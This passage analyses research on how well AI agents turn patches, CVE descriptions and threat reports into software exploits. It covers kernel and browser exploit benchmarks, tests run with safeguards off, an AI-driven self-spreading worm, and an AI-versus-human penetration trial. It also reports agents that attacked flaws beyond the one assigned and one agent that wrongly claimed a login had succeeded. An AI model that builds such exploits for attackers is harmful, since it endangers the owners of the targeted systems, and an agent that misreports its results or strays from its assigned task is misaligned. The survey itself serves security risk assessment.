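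The scores call for some caution because nobody ran the exploits. GPT-5.2 compared each draft with a published exploit and marked it out of 26, with only five marks for targeting the right flaw in the right way. Other marks were for clear documentation or for avoiding damage to the target, which an attacker may not care about. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, and came second on the code-execution flaws with 16.1, behind o3's 17.0. GPT-5 scored 4.1, below the much older GPT-4o. That probably reflects refusals more than inability, since GPT-5 had refused over 82 percent of exploit requests in early trials. The level-by-level pattern is therefore evidence of how highly GPT-5.2 rated the drafts, and those ratings could rise without the exploits getting closer to working.

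The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on more than 4,500 flaws with cleaned-up exploits. Its score rose from 6.6 to 9.4 on the code-running flaws but fell from 13.5 to 10.2 on the file-access flaws. The researchers suspect that success on the file-access flaws depends more on remembering simple patterns, which the training may have disturbed.

### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

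Models have become much better at finding flaws unaided since 2024, so they may need descriptions less. Schneier's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* reproduces the abstract of a follow-up by Fang's group, which reported that a team of agents could exploit flaws nobody had described to them. The group used a team because a single agent explored too few kinds of attack. By 2026, Anthropic was reporting that engineers with no formal security training had asked Claude Mythos Preview to work overnight on finding a way to run code on a target, and had a complete working exploit in the morning. Anthropic was describing its own model and did not report how many such attempts failed.

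A model that can find flaws on its own may still miss the ones that defenders publish. *CyberGym* ran two models on 431 open-source projects without hints. GPT-4.1 found seven new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with only four in common. At that level of ability, an attacker would still learn from published reports about many flaws that their own model had missed. Stronger models may find more of the same flaws. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, jefftk cites a 2026 case in which two people independently reported the same flaw nine hours apart, and attributes this to the number of groups now scanning the same software with AI.

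Even if a model could eventually find everything, a description would still save time and money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, which is 5 percent without the description and 40 percent with it. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Without description | With description | Information gain |
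|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| 10 | 40% | 99% | 59 points |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 8 points |

An attacker allowed 50 attempts succeeds almost as often without the description as with it, but needs 20 attempts on average instead of 2.5. At the $3.52 per attempt that Fang and colleagues paid, that is about $70 instead of $9. The extra attempts might not matter to a well-funded attacker with one valuable target, but they would matter to someone working through hundreds of flaws or trying to exploit a flaw before it is patched.

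Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that has misunderstood a program may misunderstand it every time. For flaws like that, a description is just as useful however many attempts the attacker can pay for. None of these experiments measured how success changes with spending for a current model with and without the documents, so how much of the benefit has shifted from a higher success rate to a lower cost is still a guess.

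A case from October 2026 fits the idea that information still saves time. The security company Wiz had found serious flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web, with the help of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the timeline Willison quotes, Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August and the patched releases came out on 21 October. A video that partly described the flaws sped up other people's work on proofs of concept, which spread more widely on the day of the release. It helped them even though models capable of finding the first flaw had been available to at least some outsiders for two months. Others may have found the flaw in that time and kept quiet.

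### Rumours and early fixes

The least informative source in these cases is a rumour. Madhavapeddy's August 2026 account of a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml web library, made the strongest claim for hints, which was that a rumour of a flaw is enough to produce an exploit. Sapphire Livingstone, an outside researcher, had found the flaw, reported it and helped fix it.

The fix was proposed before a release was available, and that order matters more than the ten minutes between the proposal and the first suspicious requests. Madhavapeddy, quoted by Willison, says that discussion of a fix normally takes a few days and that a release within a week or two is reasonable. The project later published version 6.3.0 with a security advisory, and in its notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, it asked users to upgrade as soon as possible. On the usual timetable, an attacker who understood the fix at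 once would have had days or weeks before ordinary users had a release to install.

Madhavapeddy concluded that automated watchers were following public repositories, which is a plausible guess. jefftk points out that reading every code change has become more worthwhile because so many security fixes are now appearing, and that having a model judge each change is getting cheaper. Server logs could help distinguish such watchers from routine scanning. If the same requests had been arriving every few hours for weeks, the timing was a coincidence. If they began that day, and appeared on other sites running cohttp but not on sites running something else, somebody was probably reading the repository. Even then, the logs would not show whether the reader was a model, a person or a simple script looking for suspicious words.

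In Madhavapeddy's own test, his agents found the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. This is better evidence about models, but the case was easy. Web programmers have known this type of flaw for decades, and knowing the type leaves only a few places to look.

### Imitating malware from threat reports

Unlike a CVE description, a threat report describes how an attacker behaved, and it usually leaves out the code. The most direct test of what a model can do with such a report is still the Trend Micro experiment by Flores and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4 turned a report on the group Earth Alux into similar but unfinished malware. Starting from code is easier, because an attacker with only a report has to write the malware first. The Cisco researchers cite a system called LLMalMorph, which rewrites existing Windows malware and reduced antivirus detection by 10 to 15 percent.

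A capable model has already learned common malware techniques in training. A fair test of what the report adds would give one agent the report and another a plain list of the functions the program needs, then compare how well the two resulting programs work and evade detection. If they performed about equally, the report would have added little beyond a resemblance to Earth Alux. That resemblance could still help someone who wanted investigators to blame the wrong group.

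### Research papers as the source

Papers on new defences are the most detailed defensive writing, because other researchers have to be able to check them. The clearest experiments concern image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. AI-Guardian, a defence against such attacks, appeared at a leading security conference in 2023.

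Later that year Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking such defences, used GPT-4 to break AI-Guardian. His paper, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, reports that the defence's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 98 percent to 8 percent. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code, sometimes faster than Carlini thought he could have. But it was Carlini who read the AI-Guardian paper, spotted the weakness and told the model what to build, so GPT-4 only saved him the work of coding the attack.

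*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini and colleagues, asks agents to break defences against altered images without human help. *CyberGym* lists it at 75 tasks. One agent broke 75 percent of the defences from teaching exercises but only 13 percent of those from real research. A stronger model broke 21 percent of the research defences but only 54 percent of the exercises, so success on tidy problems was a poor guide to success on the messy code that researchers publish. These results are from early 2025, and a current model would probably do better. They also don't show how much an agent learns from the paper describing a defence, since the code alone might be enough to find the weakness.

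## Turning security patches into attacks

A CVE description sums up a flaw in a sentence or two, while a patch contains the exact change that removed it. An attacker who starts from the patch still has five things to do:

1. Locate the change. In open-source software, anyone can read it. In closed software, the attacker has to compare the old and new program files, which lack most of the names and comments that make code readable. A single update may also mix the fix with hundreds of unrelated changes.
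2. Infer the flaw, by working out what could go wrong in the old version that can't go wrong in the new one.
3. Trigger it, with an input that reaches the faulty code while the program is in the right state. The result is a proof of concept, usually a crash.
4. Turn the trigger into control. Most of the flaws discussed here are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should leave alone. A crash shows that this has happened, but control means that the attacker can choose what the program reads, writes and finally runs.
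5. Get past the remaining protections. Operating systems and browsers assume that some flaws will slip through. They place programs at unpredictable locations in memory, stop them at signs of tampering, and confine them to sandboxes, which are closed-off areas with little access to the rest of the machine.

In 2008, Errata Security complained that researchers had automated only a small part of this work. Language models now complete the first three stages for most of the flaws researchers have tested them on. The studies disagree mainly about the last two stages.

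### Reaching the flaw

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on devices from cloud servers to phones, and researchers had considered its flaws particularly hard for language models to reproduce. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 100 kernel flaws that people had already exploited for a Google reward programme. The agent received the patch for each flaw and the unpatched kernel, and had no internet access. Using GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it triggered 56 of the flaws in one run. Each attempt took an average of 19 minutes and cost an average of $4.

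A second run triggered 52 flaws, some of them new, bringing the total to 63. A third attempt at the remaining 37 triggered one more, and further repeats triggered none, so the attempts were clearly not independent. The agent did about as well on flaws from after the model's knowledge cutoff (22 of 42) as on older ones (34 of 58), so memory probably contributed little.

The researchers examined 13 flaws that the agent never triggered and for which a human expert had published an explanation. In eight cases, the agent had misunderstood the flaw. In one, the patch and the developers' note about it concerned one kind of object in memory, so the agent tried to corrupt that kind. The real exploit corrupted a related kind that neither text mentioned. Three other failures came from the test set-up, and two came from flaws that appear only if two operations overlap within a very short time. The agent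 triggered only seven of all 24 such timing flaws, compared with 49 of the other 76 flaws.

Developers usually attach a short message explaining each change. When Pu and colleagues removed these messages and left only the code, the number of flaws the agent triggered fell from 56 to 39, a drop of 17 percentage points. The agent triggered 23 flaws only with the messages and six only without them. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because in two identical runs, 11 flaws were triggered only in one run and seven only in the other. Most of the messages acknowledged a problem without explaining how to trigger it, but even these helped.

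High scores on *CyberGym* also measure only this part of the work. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports a score of 88.45 percent for a system that coordinates more than 100 agents, but the score does not measure how many of the flaws would have let someone take over a machine.

### Anthropic's test on Firefox

Xiao and colleagues went further and studied whether models could turn a patch into a working exploit. In June 2026 they reported results for several Anthropic models with the safeguards switched off. The first set of tasks came from 18 fixes to SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript in web pages. Mozilla had shipped the fixes in Firefox 148 and 149, in February and March.

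The models worked in an isolated container without internet access. They received the source code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and runnable versions of the engine from before and after the fix. They did not receive the advisory, the original bug report, or the developers' test for the fix, which might have triggered the flaw directly.

Six models each had three attempts per flaw. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and the older Opus 4.5 only two. Mythos Preview's fastest trigger took about 12 minutes, and 13 of its 14 took no more than 40 minutes each. SecurityWeek reported that Opus 4.8 produced its first in eight minutes. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 differed more clearly in reliability. When the researchers ran 50 attempts at every flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 on one.

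For the exploit test, the researchers supplied a working trigger and allowed three more attempts. An exploit counted only if it read the secret file through the old version of the engine and failed on the patched one. Mythos Preview turned eight of its 14 triggers into exploits. Opus 4.8 had come close to it at triggering flaws, with 11 triggers, but turned only two into exploits. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one exploit each.

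Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These are best-case times. For each flaw, the researchers added the time of the fastest successful attempt at the trigger to the time of the fastest successful attempt at the exploit. The slowest of the eight took about 12 hours, so an attacker would have to work on all the flaws at once to finish in that time. Even so, the median fix had been public in Mozilla's code for 19 days before users could install a release containing it.

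### The Windows kernel

The second set of tasks came from 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. The models had the old and new program files, a list of changed functions, Microsoft's advisory, the function names that Microsoft makes public and a rough reconstruction of the old code. They could test their attempts on a running copy of the vulnerable system. All 21 flaws let someone who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it, so a remote attacker would first need another way to run programs there.

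Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total, or roughly $120 each. Opus 4.8 triggered 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each. Only Mythos Preview took full control of the machine, using eight of the flaws, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per exploit. According to SecurityWeek, it did this within 18 hours. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 gained the separate abilities it needed, including reading and writing memory of its choice, but could not combine them.

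In its advisories, Microsoft estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had rated 14 of the 21 "less likely" or "unlikely", and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and five of the other seven, so a low rating did not indicate that a flaw would be hard to trigger. But the ratings concern exploitation, and exploiting a flaw takes more than causing a crash. Xiao and colleagues mention one full exploit for a flaw rated "unlikely" but do not say how many of the 14 were exploited. The ratings could therefore still be a reasonable guide to which flaws are hard to exploit, although administrators who use them to postpone updates should be less confident than before.

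### How far the result carries over to real attacks

Anthropic designed the test, ran it on its own models and graded the results. It also switched off safeguards that ordinary customers would face. At the time, Mythos Preview was available only to selected users. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in another Anthropic study, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that they expected similarly capable models to become widely available within six to 12 months.

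The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own. In the full browser, the engine runs inside a further sandbox, which an attacker must also escape to take over the computer. No model had to find a victim, deliver anything to a live target or avoid detection. Each headline figure counts a flaw as solved if any of three attempts worked, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

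The study also had no human control group. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can turn a month's patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon". Their results don't fully support this, because Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each set, and the slower exploits took most of a day. Experts had also built the test environment, prepared the program files and written the software that checked each attempt. The study makes it plausible that a beginner with good enough tools could do the same, but it didn't test any beginners.

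### From a crash to control

Lee (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured how far models get between a crash and full control. He collected 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, and split the work of exploiting them into 16 steps that software can check. An agent receives the vulnerable engine and the patch. It gets credit for reaching the faulty code, causing a crash, gaining limited control inside V8's own sandbox, escaping from that sandbox, and running code of its choice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, confirms in its description of the test that the usual protections stay on throughout.

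Publicly available models routinely triggered the flaws but did not reliably escape the sandbox. Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. The other model to do this was GPT-5.5, with two flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Cheng and colleagues ran the Claude models themselves and gave the records to the benchmark's makers, who verified the results. The figure of 21 is generous in that it counts a flaw if the model succeeded in any of six runs. In three of those runs, the test software prompted the model to keep working if it stopped early or to finish if time was short.

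Some of these flaws already had public exploits, so a model might have memorized part of the answer. Mythos Preview probably did more than that in at least one case, where the public exploits worked only some of the time and it built one that worked nearly every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same approach but dismissed it as too complex.

Access to source code makes all of this easier. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only compiled programs, as Anthropic did with Windows, but on a larger scale and with less help. Its 100 tasks come from 53 open-source projects that handle data such as images, documents and network traffic. The agent gets the old and new versions of a program with the names stripped out, no description of the flaw, and one attempt. Its attack counts as an exploit only if it retrieves a secret from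 a separate machine running the old version.

| Agent | Flaws triggered (of 100) | Flaws exploited | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38 | 5.8 hours |

Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because some crashes can't be turned into anything worse. But 22 of the tasks were clearly exploitable, since at least one agent succeeded on each. On these 22, Codex stopped at a crash twice, Claude 13 times and Kimi 17 times. In a task based on the data library Apache Arrow, all three agents caused the same kind of crash. Claude concluded that the flaw allowed only reading memory, and Kimi could not overwrite anything useful. Codex kept changing the input until the program overwrote data that later affected what the program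 ran.

### How much the patch contributes

Wijayadi and colleagues also tested Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the patched program, a comparison that Xiao and colleagues left out. Codex triggered 11 flaws and exploited two without the patched program, and triggered 18 and exploited five with it, at a slightly lower average cost. That is an information gain of 35 percentage points for triggering a flaw and 15 for exploiting it.

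The gain for exploits is only three tasks and could easily be chance. The gain for triggers looks firmer, but a separate experiment in the paper casts doubt on it. Codex attempted 20 tasks three times each with both programs available. On average, it triggered 68 percent of the flaws in a single run and exploited 12 percent, not far above its 55 and 10 percent without the patch. The paper does not state whether these were the same 20 tasks. If they were, much of the apparent gain came from one lucky run. Running each task several times with and without the patch would show how much of the gain is real.

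Records of the agents' actions give some independent evidence that the gain was real. Of the 26 successful exploits in the main test, 17 used a flaw that the comparison of old and new programs had pointed to directly. In seven more, the comparison influenced where the agent looked, and in two its role was unclear. GPT-5.6 assigned these labels, but it had to cite specific steps in the record for each one.

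In four of the seven indirect cases, the patch helped by ruling a flaw out. Codex found the repaired flaw, judged it too weak to give control, and looked for a stronger one. This can work because old versions of software often contain several flaws.

A CVE description added little once the agents had the patch. On 50 tasks, Codex triggered 45 flaws without a description and 43 with one, and its exploits fell from 12 to 10. With a description, Kimi triggered three more flaws and exploited one. These differences are small enough to be noise. A description may therefore be nearly useless to an attacker who already has the patch and a capable agent, even if it would help one who has nothing else.

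### What protections still stop

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the last two stages by giving the agent much of what the first three would produce. The benchmark, published in May, has 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. For many of the V8 flaws, the researchers took that input from tests that developers had published with the fix. Xiao and colleagues removed this sort of material from their Firefox tasks.

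With the main protections switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and the other four models 15 or fewer. Mythos Preview kept finding exploits when the researchers extended the limit to six hours, so the two-hour result understates what it can do. GPT-5.5 exploited more kernel flaws than Mythos Preview, 22 compared with 12.

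The researchers then switched the protections on and repeated the successful tasks:

| Model | Protections off | Protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models together | 38 | 0 |

Protections designed to stop human attackers still blocked most of these attacks. In *CyberBinGym*, the researchers took the 20 tasks Codex had succeeded at and rebuilt the programs with standard hardening. Codex then exploited only two of them, though it still triggered 15 of the flaws.

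Both experiments exaggerate the effect of the protections because they repeated only tasks where the attack had already succeeded, and some repeats would have failed anyway. The averages from Codex's three runs at 20 tasks imply that it exploited three tasks once and two tasks twice. At that rate, a repeat of a successful attempt would work only about 29 percent of the time. Without the protections, Codex might therefore have exploited again about six of the 20 tasks it had already exploited, so it is fairer to compare its two successes under the protections with six than with 20. This is a rough estimate from five tasks, but it suggests that much of the fall from 20 to two was due to chance.

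Safety filters had an even larger effect than the protections, at least for someone using the model in the ordinary way. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default filters on for GPT-5.5, every attempt failed, and 88 percent ended before the agent took any action. They used the same plain instructions each time and did not try to disguise the request, whereas an attacker would.

The agents also broke into many targets through flaws other than the assigned one. Counting these break-ins raises Mythos Preview's successes from 157 tasks to 226 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 210. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying, but occasionally it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched elsewhere. In a third test by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview was given no flaw to start from, but it still found and exploited all 12 vulnerable smart contracts (programs that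 control cryptocurrency) in a simulation, with eight attempts at each. An attacker with a model this good may use a patch mainly as a place to start looking, and fixing the published flaw would not fix the others.

### Why the success rates differ

Taken alone, Anthropic's figures suggest that a model can exploit almost half of new patches. Lee's result for V8 is similar, but the two largest tests suggest a fifth or fewer. The tests differ in more than the model:

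| Test | Flaws | What the agent had | Protections | Flaws exploited by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | 18 | Source patch | Engine outside the browser | 8 (44%) |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | 21 | Old and new programs, advisory | On | 8 (38%) |
| Lee, V8 | 41 | Vulnerable engine and patch | On | 21 (51%) |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | 100 | Old and new programs | Mostly off | 20 (20%) |
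| Wang and colleagues | 898 | Source, description and trigger | Off | 157 (17%) |

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of flaws. Microsoft had already classified all 21 Windows flaws as ways to gain control of a machine, and Lee took his 41 from a tracker of V8 exploits. The two larger benchmarks draw mainly on crashes found by fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. Many such crashes may be impossible to exploit. Wang and colleagues found that exploitation succeeded more often on V8 flaws reported by people than on those found by a fuzzer. With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of their 185 V8 flaws, or 9 percent, compared with 51 percent of Lee's. Both tests used the same model and engine, but Lee also supplied the patch and counted the best of six runs.

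Results also depend on the effort put into each flaw. Anthropic's $15,700 averaged about $750 for each of the 21 Windows flaws, compared with $28 per task for Codex in *CyberBinGym*. Some of that gap may reflect the model's price rather than the amount of work. But extra attempts clearly helped in the three-run experiment, where Codex's exploit rate rose from 12 percent for one attempt to 25 percent for the best of three.

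The agents in *CyberBinGym* also had less information. Their programs had no function names, and the median update changed about 1,000 lines across 30 files, so the fix was harder to find. The benchmark shares 41 flaws with *ExploitGym*, allowing a rough comparison. Agents with the source code, a description and a ready-made trigger broke into 18 of the 41 targets, while agents with only the compiled programs broke into nine. Codex had found a valid trigger for nine of the ten targets that it alone failed to break into, so it could usually cause a crash. Source code would have made it easier to see what the crash could lead to.

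Much of the remaining difference between the studies comes from the model tested, since *CyberBinGym* did not include Mythos Preview. Anthropic's next best model in the June study, Opus 4.8, exploited two of 18 Firefox flaws and none of the 21 in Windows, which is close to the 6 percent that Opus 5 later exploited in the compiled programs. Without Mythos Preview, the studies agree fairly well that most models could trigger a published flaw and few could exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploit skill, but its index draws partly on the same benchmarks, so it is not independent confirmation.

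An attacker can choose which flaws to work on and doesn't need a representative sample, as a benchmark does. An attacker who picks only patches for programs that others have exploited before would probably succeed at rates closer to those for Windows and V8 than to those for fuzzer crashes. They would still need a model about as good as Mythos Preview and perhaps $2,000 per exploit.

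## How AI attackers and human attackers use the same information

The studies of patches tested models without a human comparison group. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. In this trial from December 2025, AI agents attacked the same live network as professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the flaws. The trial did not start from a particular patch or advisory, so it compares how well they attack a network rather than how they use a given document.

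### Professionals and agents on one network

The network belonged to a large university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and a student-level account, and could actively work for up to ten hours over four days. In ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent system, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents and a separate module checks their findings. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mixture of models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten. Flaws earned more points if they were hard to find and exploit, and severe flaws were given extra weight.

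| Rank (of 15) | Attacker | Findings | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | about $60 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | about $60 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| 11 | OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | not reported |
| 13 | Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | about $60 |

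The researchers estimate that a typical professional costs $60 an hour. The second-place finish and the $18 rate belong to different versions of ARTEMIS, though the abstract mentions them close together. The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much per hour as a professional.

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run code on a Windows machine through its remote-control web page. The AI agent ARTEMIS could not use the graphical page properly. It searched online for known flaws in the product, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. But it broke into an old server that none of the professionals managed to attack. They gave up because the server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load its page. ARTEMIS connected from the command line instead.

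The researchers then took four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and asked the GPT-5 version to look for each with five different amounts of help. It found the flaw in seven of 12 attempts with a low, medium or high level of hints, and in one of eight with only general information or the name of the machine. They concluded that ARTEMIS could carry out these attacks but had not recognised where to try them. The sample is small, with one attempt per flaw at each level. But an advisory provides this kind of pointer, so an agent like ARTEMIS may gain more from one than a professional who would have spotted the flaw anyway.

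The models in the trial are now several generations old. The university's IT staff also knew about the trial and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so neither the AI nor the human attackers had to avoid detection.

### Breadth of reading

People reported 48,244 CVEs in 2025, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026). At about 132 a day, spending five minutes on each would take a person 11 hours a day, so human attackers specialise or read only about the products they care about. An agent can search the whole catalogue whenever it meets an unfamiliar program. General-purpose models also contain some information about many kinds of system. Bajaj and colleagues used them to look for flaws in Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, the core of Apple's operating systems, firmware and web applications.

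In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested what an attacker can do with this breadth. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of exploits, so patching the few flaws they targeted stopped them. Guan and colleagues built a worm that used a language model to plan a separate attack on each machine. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware, and it was small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

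The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The paper gives the first figure as 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 is 70 percent of the 33 machines and 73.8 percent of the 31.3 flaws the worm correctly identified. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and none had active defences, so a real network would be considerably harder to attack.

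Some of the planted flaws were in the CVE catalogue and often had public exploit code. Others were known only by type, such as a default password or a web form that passes commands to the server. The worm exploited 52 percent of the first kind and 55 percent of the second, averaged over the machines. These rates do not show whether public exploit code made a difference, because the two groups were different flaws on different machines, and the second may have been easier to exploit. The worm also had a library of guidance on common attacks, so it had more to work from than the name of a weakness.

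They also added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three, Copy Fail and the Linux flaw Dirty Frag, it received a single document with publicly available exploit instructions and succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. Much of this is closer to copying than to learning, and they did not test the worm without the document for comparison. A competent person could follow the same instructions, but would have to notice the document, see which machines it applied to and attack them one by one. Every copy of the worm could look it up when it reached a suitable machine.

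### Speed and parallel attempts

One professional in the December trial noted a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS started a sub-agent on each promising lead as it appeared, running up to eight at once and just under three on average. A human team can divide work too, but it needs another skilled person for each extra lead.

Exploit writing suits this way of working because an exploit is hard to build but usually easy to check (*Rising From the Ashes*, 2026). An agent with a copy of the target can try something, see whether it worked and try again. On easy targets this takes little time. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four small or older models 100 times each against a server with deliberately weak services. When a run succeeded, the first break-in typically came within 15 to 30 seconds.

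More attempts help less when an agent repeats the same misunderstanding, as Pu and colleagues' kernel agent did. Failed attempts on a live network can also leave traces that defenders can find. Some agents are quick only because they stop early. In the December trial, Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and another system, CyAgent, did so in just under two hours, while the professionals kept finding flaws throughout their time.

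### Cost

An hourly rate says little unless one knows what the hour produces. A fairer measure for the trial is

cost per valid finding = (cost of the work + cost of checking false findings) ÷ valid findings

Over the ten scored hours, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $182 and produced six valid findings, or $30 per finding. The mixed version cost about $590 and produced nine, or $66 per finding. A professional at $60 an hour would cost $600 for the same ten hours, and the professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings, or $87 per finding.

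These figures leave out the time spent dismissing false findings. If a professional needed an hour for each one, which is an invented number, the cost per valid finding would rise to about $80 for both versions of ARTEMIS and $89 for the professionals, and most of the cheaper agent's advantage would disappear. The comparison also leaves out how serious each flaw was and the cost of building and supervising ARTEMIS.

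Harder work costs much more, such as the roughly $2,000 per Windows kernel exploit in Anthropic's study. Guan and colleagues argue that each new infection by their worm costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs its model on its victims' processors. In the main experiments, however, the researchers ran the model on their own processors. They tested the takeover of a victim's processor separately, and the whole process succeeded in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

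### Depth of expertise

Bajaj and colleagues' paper, published in October 2026, describes a case where wide reading was not enough. The researchers had used models to help find a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code that could make it release the same memory twice. It was a timing flaw, which Pu and colleagues' agent could seldom trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the cause from a crash report and wrote a proof of concept in several hours, after many failures but with no manual help.

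But the agent needed a human expert's help to write the exploit. The researchers gave it a collection of public and private exploit techniques. A protection in the kernel detected the double release and stopped the program at once, and the agent spent two days trying and failing to get around it. It kept choosing publicly known techniques that were generally relevant but did not suit how this kernel arranges memory, and it discovered each mismatch only when it got an error. A human expert could rule such techniques out beforehand. The expert got past the protection by using an unrelated part of the kernel and told the agent which technique to use next. The agent then finished the exploit, which won $10,000 from the same Google reward programme that had supplied Pu and colleagues' flaws.

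Part of the reason may be the published writing itself. An account of an exploit explains why a technique worked on one version of one system, but it is less likely to list all the later changes that would stop it working. An expert knows many of these changes from having worked on the code. The agent had to find them by trial and error, which is much riskier on someone else's machine than on a private copy of the target.

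This was one exploit, in a paper mostly about finding flaws, and Opus 4.6 was not the strongest model even then. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still need human expertise at critical steps. That conclusion is probably too general. Mythos Preview had already exploited Windows kernel flaws without an expert stepping in. *Aftershock* (November 2026) reports 17 verified exploits that an automated system developed from known Linux kernel bugs for Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. Together, the exploits cover the whole period from each phone's release to October 2026.

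But the same system ran out of budget on three flaws for which people had already published exploits. *Aftershock* suggests that the agent may not have known the necessary techniques, including those for timing-dependent flaws. Experts therefore still seem to have an advantage, but now only on particular kinds of flaw.

### False findings

The professionals in the December trial submitted 71 findings, of which 69 (97 percent) were valid. The five agent systems that found anything submitted 41, of which 27 (66 percent) were valid. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had answered "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have seen. The professionals generally checked their tools' output by hand before reporting it.

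Maintainers of open-source software have the same problem with the reports they receive. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page says that many AI-written reports invent theoretical consequences, and that overloaded maintainers sometimes have to ignore poor-quality reports. However, accuracy seems to have improved quickly. The developer Willy Tarreau, whom Willison quotes in April 2026, said that the extra reports sent to the kernel's security list the year before were mostly "AI slop", but that most reports were now correct.

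False findings are probably less of a problem for an attacker than for a maintainer. The maintainer has to read every report, while an attacker with a copy of the target can run each exploit and discard the ones that fail. Without a copy, the attacker has to try each false lead on the real system, which someone may be watching.

### Learning kept between targets

Human attackers improve with practice, but a model's weights do not change while it is being used. An agent can therefore keep what it learns from one target only in its notes or in its context window, which has a limited length.

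In Erdem's experiment, agents differed widely in how often they used a simple discovery. One service on the test server exposed a file with a password that also worked on another service. A small model called qwen2.5-coder tried the password there in 57 percent of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite never did. In the abstract, Erdem links this to how much of the conversation each model could still see. That may explain the result for qwen2.5-coder, which kept the whole conversation, but it can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, which, according to the paper, saw only about the last five exchanges, like Claude and Gemini. GPT-4o-mini took more steps per run, which may have given it more chances to try the password.

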